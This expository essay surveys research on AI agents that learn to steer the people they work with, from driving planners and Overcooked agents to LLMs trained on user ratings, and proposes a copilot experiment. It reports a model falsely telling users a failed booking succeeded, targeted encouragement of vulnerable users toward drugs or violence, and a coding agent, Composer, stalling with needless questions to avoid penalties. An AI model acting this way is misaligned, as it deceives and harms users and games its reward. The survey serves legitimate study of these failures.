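The drifting copilot is an invented example, but researchers have built agents that earn reward by changing what real people do. In most of these experiments, the designers wanted the agent to influence people, so the results are good evidence that an agent can steer people but weaker evidence that an agent meant only to help would end up doing so.

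### Cars that plan around a driver's reactions

Early autonomous cars predicted where other drivers would go and kept out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that also considered how a driver would respond to the car. It needs a model of the driver, which they obtained by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from people's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The planner then chooses the car's actions a_R to maximise

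R(s, a_R, g(s, a_R))

Here s is the traffic situation, g is the driver's predicted response and R is the car's total reward. Because the calculation includes the driver's response, the planner finds manoeuvres that change that response. The car merged in front of drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres. Some helped the drivers and others delayed them, but the calculation treats both alike because R is the car's own reward.

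*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes an extended version that also uses the driver's actions as evidence of what the driver wants, much as a copilot uses key presses. The car can make small probing movements to learn more about someone's driving style or attention.

This kind of influence wears off. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a simulated car for slowing a human driver and avoiding collisions. The people earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, so the two sides had opposite aims on speed. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and 45 others chose online between yielding and passing. Each person had 12 rounds on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout.

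At first the car slowed people down. By the last round, the online participants passed it significantly more often and the drivers got significantly further. The drivers had practised without the car until they scored like experts, so they probably improved partly by learning what the car would do. In the car's model, though, people always respond to a manoeuvre in the same way.

Sagheb and colleagues then had the robot account for the person's learning when it planned. A simplified version rewards the robot for keeping the person uncertain about what it is trying to achieve. They tested this version with a drone that repeatedly crossed the path of 11 people carrying blocks. The drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late, and over 25 crossings it spent significantly less time backing off than a drone using the older method.

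In another driving study, 20 people met the full version 30 times on the highway and 30 times at the intersection. They made less progress than against the older planner, even when the researchers added random noise to its actions. They also found the full version harder to predict and felt they had changed their own driving more.

The car's reward rose while the drivers made less progress, which would be exploitation if they were its pilots and mainly wanted progress. But the researchers designed the two rewards to conflict, and the car planned its moves from a model instead of learning them from raw control inputs. The study is relevant to copilots because it shows that people can learn to resist influence with enough practice, and that a system can partly prevent this by being hard to read.

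### Learning a partner's habits from reward

A robot can also learn to influence people without a ready-made model of what they want. In *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022), a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks across a table, and a person stacked them into a tower. The robot's reward was 0 if the blocks were in a target order that only the robot had, and −800 if none was in the right place. Someone who takes the nearest block first and builds upwards makes a different tower from someone who builds downwards, so the robot had to learn each person's habit.

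It never observed the habit. Its only evidence was its own movements and rewards over recent rounds, which its software, RILI, uses in three steps:

1. An encoder condenses the recent rounds into a few numbers that represent what the partner will do next.
2. A decoder uses those numbers to predict the reward for a given movement. The two networks train together to make this prediction accurate.
3. A policy receives the same numbers and learns, by reinforcement learning, to maximise reward over the current round and later ones.

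The policy can increase its reward in later rounds by changing what the partner does next. With a new partner, the robot keeps its policy fixed and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then picks the previously used movement with the highest predicted reward.

The robot trained with four simulated partners and then worked with eighteen people for 35 rounds each, using RILI with some and an older method with the rest. The researchers asked the participants to build from the top down, from the middle out or from the ends in. In the last five rounds, RILI earned significantly more reward than the older method, which often left all the blocks at a similar distance and so gave people no reason to pick one block before another.

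The participants didn't have a tower of their own in mind, so the robot couldn't defeat their intent. It decoded how they reacted and used this to get the tower it was rewarded for. A robot can therefore decode a person accurately and still shape their behavior. A copilot that learns how each pilot responds has the information it needs to steer that pilot.

In a game of tag, a program using the same approach learned to catch people who were trying to hide from it. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022), 22 people hid on the edge of a circle and could move up to a quarter of the way around it between rounds. The program had never played before, and it received more reward the closer it finished to the hidden person. It learned from 15,000 rounds with real people, or about 680 per person. It caught people 37% more often than LILI, an older method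 that assumes everyone follows the same rules when reacting to the robot.

The program started every round in the upper half of the circle, so when people hid there, it earned more and their own aim was served less well. During the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. RILI could have caused this by finishing some rounds near the bottom, because people in early trials always fled to the point opposite the pursuer. Among these experiments with real people, this is the closest that a policy trained on reward came to exploiting them.

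It was still an open contest against a program built to influence its opponent. The comparison with LILI also leaves some doubt about the cause, because the two methods differ in how well they predict people. A better comparison would be the same network trained to maximize only the current round's reward. If people then hid in the upper half less often, the difference would come from the incentive to influence them. The study shows that a small group can supply far more training data than the lander study had, if each round takes only a click.

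Parekh and Losey also ran a cooperative test with 11 people, in which the robot earned reward for reaching towards whichever of five blocks the person had chosen. With LILI, the robot reached for the middle block 86.7% of the time, although people chose it in only 33.6% of rounds. The robot was mostly ignoring its partner and making a safe choice, since the middle block is never far from the right one. Two participants tried to help by copying the robot's previous choice, so they ended up choosing the middle block too, which made the robot's fixed habit look like good coordination.

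RILI matched the human's choice more often with 10 of the 11 people. Its training also rewarded it when the partner chose the block on the right, the easiest for the arm to reach. There is little sign that this bonus led RILI to influence anyone's choices. People working with RILI chose one of the two end blocks in 41% of rounds, close to the 40% expected if they chose evenly among all five. The researchers had asked participants to keep to a consistent pattern, which left little room for influence.

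### Influence that no one had demonstrated

These robots learned to influence their partners by trial and error. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) showed that an agent can also learn this through offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recorded experience with no new attempts. The recordings came from pairs of people playing a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which players cook, plate and deliver soup. Twenty recordings were of ordinary play. In five others, one player earned a little extra for moving ingredients to the counters, without the other player knowing.

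The researchers then changed the reward. In one kitchen, a soup was worth double if the agent's human partner delivered it. The trained agent put a plate on the counter near the partner and went to fetch ingredients. Nobody in the recordings had passed a plate this way. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup.

The recordings did contain the parts. In some, a player put down a plate picked up by mistake, and in others, a player used a plate that happened to be nearby. Suppose a player with a plate nearby delivers the soup half the time, and a delivery is worth 2. Ignoring discounting, the situation "plate near partner" then has a value of 1. When Q-learning processes the recording of the mistake, it adds the immediate reward of 0 to the next situation's value of 1, so putting down the plate gets a value of 1 even if nothing came of it in that game. A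 program that copied the players would repeat the move only as often as they made the mistake.

Ten people played with the trained agents, producing 30 games for each combination of kitchen and method. Agents trained with offline reinforcement learning scored higher than agents that copied all the recordings or only the best ones, and higher than an agent trained in simulation on games between programs. Scores rose during the games, which suggests that coordination improved as people responded.

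In another experiment, soups made only of tomatoes were worth double. This agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from recent play. It blocked the partner's way to the onions and returned to its own work once the partner turned towards the tomatoes. The recordings it learned from may have included attempts at influence, because the researchers had told one player in each pair about the bonus and told the other that they were missing information. The evidence that an agent can learn influence without examples therefore comes from the plate experiment.

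The tomato experiment included a control with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the methods scored about the same with this partner, so the agent's advantage with people came from changing their behavior rather than from cooking better.

This is close to the robot that Carroll and colleagues imagined, which blocks the plates until a person gives up on them. The blocking helps a partner who wants the team to score well, even if that partner doesn't know that tomatoes earn a higher reward. The agent would also have blocked a partner who simply preferred onion soup, because its reward didn't include that preference. Hong and colleagues warn that this kind of influence can do harm if the agent has the wrong objective.

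### Language models trained on ratings

None of these agents depended on the person's approval for its reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied agents that did. They trained a language model with eight billion parameters to earn good ratings from simulated users, which were themselves language models. Each cycle had three steps:

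1. The model replied to simulated users in situations drawn from a set of 128,000.
2. The researchers collected the replies with especially good or bad ratings, as if users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. Training made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely.

A model that had already been through safety training, and started out almost entirely harmless, learned to exploit ratings within a few cycles. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. This fits the definition of exploitation because the ratings went up even though the users had no ticket.

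In other cases, whether the model served the user well depends on whose judgement counts. In conversations like therapy sessions, some simulated users told the model that they strongly wanted to take drugs or commit violence. They rated it higher when it encouraged them, so it learned to do that. It gave these users what they asked for, though most people would say it served them badly.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond in this way, while the rest rated sound advice more highly. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users and to treat everyone else properly. This targeting earns more reward but is hard to notice. Suppose vulnerable users give 1 for encouragement and 0 for sound advice, and all others do the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98, and encouraging the vulnerable users while advising the rest soundly earns 1. The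 average rises by just 0.02, but the reward in conversations with vulnerable users rises from 0 to 1.

The model had to read users accurately to find the vulnerable ones. Background information in their messages suggested that they were gullible or dependent, and the model still found them when nothing directly stated that they were gullible. As in the block towers, the policy decoded how people react and used this to raise its reward.

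Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often showed no change, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before.

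Every conversation in these experiments lasted only one or two exchanges. A short horizon protects users from an agent that needs time to wear them down, like the drifting copilot, but not from one that can exploit an existing weakness in a single reply.

Because the users were simulated, the experiments can't show how common such weaknesses are in real people. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of vulnerable users is enough to produce the effect. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people checking their answers. That is some evidence that the effect also occurs outside simulations, though these people were evaluators rather than users with their own goals.

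Messages and ratings also differ from control inputs in ways that limit the comparison with shared control. A pilot's key press takes effect almost at once, and the pilot can see the result and correct it. The key press reveals very little about the pilot's character, whereas a message can reveal someone's beliefs, moods and weaknesses in a few sentences, and the model can reply with words aimed at those weaknesses. A rating comes after the event and is itself the reward, so a user who can't see that the booking failed will reward the model for lying about it. A copilot that earns reward from a success button can earn reward for a failure in the same way only if the pilot can't see, or no longer cares, where the craft has landed.

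### Harm that earns no reward

Assistance can also leave people worse off even when the agent has no incentive to do so. The driving study by Srivastava and colleagues tested how well people drove alone after practising with help. In its racing task, 30 students drove two laps unaided, two practice laps and then two more unaided laps. During practice, some drove alone and some had ordinary blended control, in which an expert controller supplied 80% of the command. The rest had the researchers' nudging method, which steers people towards situations that suit their current skill.

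Lap times improved about five times as much after nudging as after ordinary blending. People who had practised alone improved most, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice. Nudging's sevenfold advantage over blending came from a separate parking task with another 30 people, when the car started at an unfamiliar angle. Practice was safest with blending. In simulated Lunar Lander, students trained with nudging also flew better alone afterwards than students trained with Reddy and colleagues' copilot.

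Srivastava and colleagues call the problem skill atrophy, but their comparisons with people show that ordinary assistance slowed learning, not that it took away a skill someone already had. Two practice laps would also be too few to show a gradual decline.

The nudging method reduces its help where help makes the most difference to the driver's results. If φ is its estimate of that difference, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expert's usual share of control, α, becomes

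α′ = α(1 − φ)

If the expert's share is normally 80% and φ is 0.75, the share falls to 20%.

The blended controller didn't exploit its users, because nobody trained it on their reactions and it got no reward when they learned more slowly. Designers can stop exploitation by removing the reward for the harmful influence, but this controller had no such reward. Srivastava and colleagues instead added a reward for guiding people to situations where they could learn.

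A side effect like this could still turn into exploitation, as with copilots selected for their monthly ratings. If a company keeps whichever copilot people use most, it will favour copilots that slow learning, because pilots who never learn to fly alone need help on every flight.

### Assistants trained on live users

Commercial coding tools come closer to a policy that learns from people pursuing their own aims. Cursor, which makes one, reports a problem from training its coding agent, Composer, with user feedback. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and at one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

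Some questions are useful, but because of a flaw in the reward "the incentive never reverses". The share of edits would have dropped steeply if the company had not noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. It had also corrected a simpler fault, in which training did not count Composer's broken tool calls as negative examples.

The agent's questions resemble the lander hovering to avoid a bad landing. Whenever a risky edit would lose reward on average, the agent does better by asking, even if the user's request is clear.

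Composer gained from asking a question because this avoided a penalty, and the gain would have been the same whatever the user said. It was therefore withholding help rather than exploiting the user's reactions, even though a question does change what the user does next by requiring an answer. The case still shows that training on live feedback can produce behaviour that the developers neither planned nor wanted.

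Cursor has also used reinforcement learning on Tab, the model that suggests code as people type. The aim was to have the model avoid making bad suggestions, rather than use a separate filter to hide them. If the penalty for rejected suggestions is too large, such a model could learn to withhold useful ones. Counting edits or suggestions would expose this problem, but not whether users had started to accept code they would once have rejected.

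### The missing experiment

To find out whether a copilot will exploit its pilots, researchers would need an end-to-end policy that trains on raw control inputs from people who can react to it. They would also need to know what each person wanted beforehand. None of these experiments has all of that:

| Experiment | People in training | What the agent observed of them | Who set the person's aim |
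|---|---|---|---|
| Lander copilot, Reddy and colleagues | Real, after initial training with no pilot | Key presses | The game |
| Block towers, Parekh and colleagues | Simulated, then real | Only the effect on its own reward | The researchers, who assigned a way of building |
| Tag, Parekh and Losey | Real | Only the effect on its own reward | The rules of the game |
| Overcooked, Hong and colleagues | Recorded | Their behaviour in the kitchen | The researchers' instructions |
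| Language models, Williams and colleagues | Simulated | Messages | The simulation |
| Composer, Cursor | Real | Requests and feedback | The users |

The lander study comes closest, because its copilot learned from people's key presses and the researchers knew where each person was supposed to land. But the participants didn't choose where to land, and the copilot couldn't gain by changing their minds about it.

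A version of the two-pad game could fill the gap. Pilots would choose a pad for reasons of their own and record the choice where the copilot couldn't read it. The copilot would learn from the pilot's key presses and from a success button the pilot could press after each landing. One group of copilots would train on the total reward from a long series of flights with the same pilot, and the other on the reward from each flight separately. If the first group earned more success presses than the second but landed at the recorded pad less often, that would be strong evidence of exploitation.

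Recording the choice could itself affect the result, because people who have written down "left" may hold out for the left pad longer than they otherwise would. *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (Newman, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) describes a study with the same problem, in which 99 people chose objects for a robot arm to fetch. The robot predicted each choice from the person's eye movements, so the researchers did not have to ask. Before the person announced a choice, the robot moved towards the predicted object, moved away from it or stayed still. Trends in the data and participants' comments suggested that the movement changed some people's decisions.

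Eye movements might not work as well in a fast flying game, where people have to watch the craft. Researchers could instead ask only half of the pilots to record a pad, and check whether they steer differently from the rest. The flights would also have to continue long enough for pilots to learn how the copilot behaves. In Sagheb and colleagues' first driving study, a test that stopped after a few rounds would have found an influence, but people had largely learned to resist it by the twelfth round.
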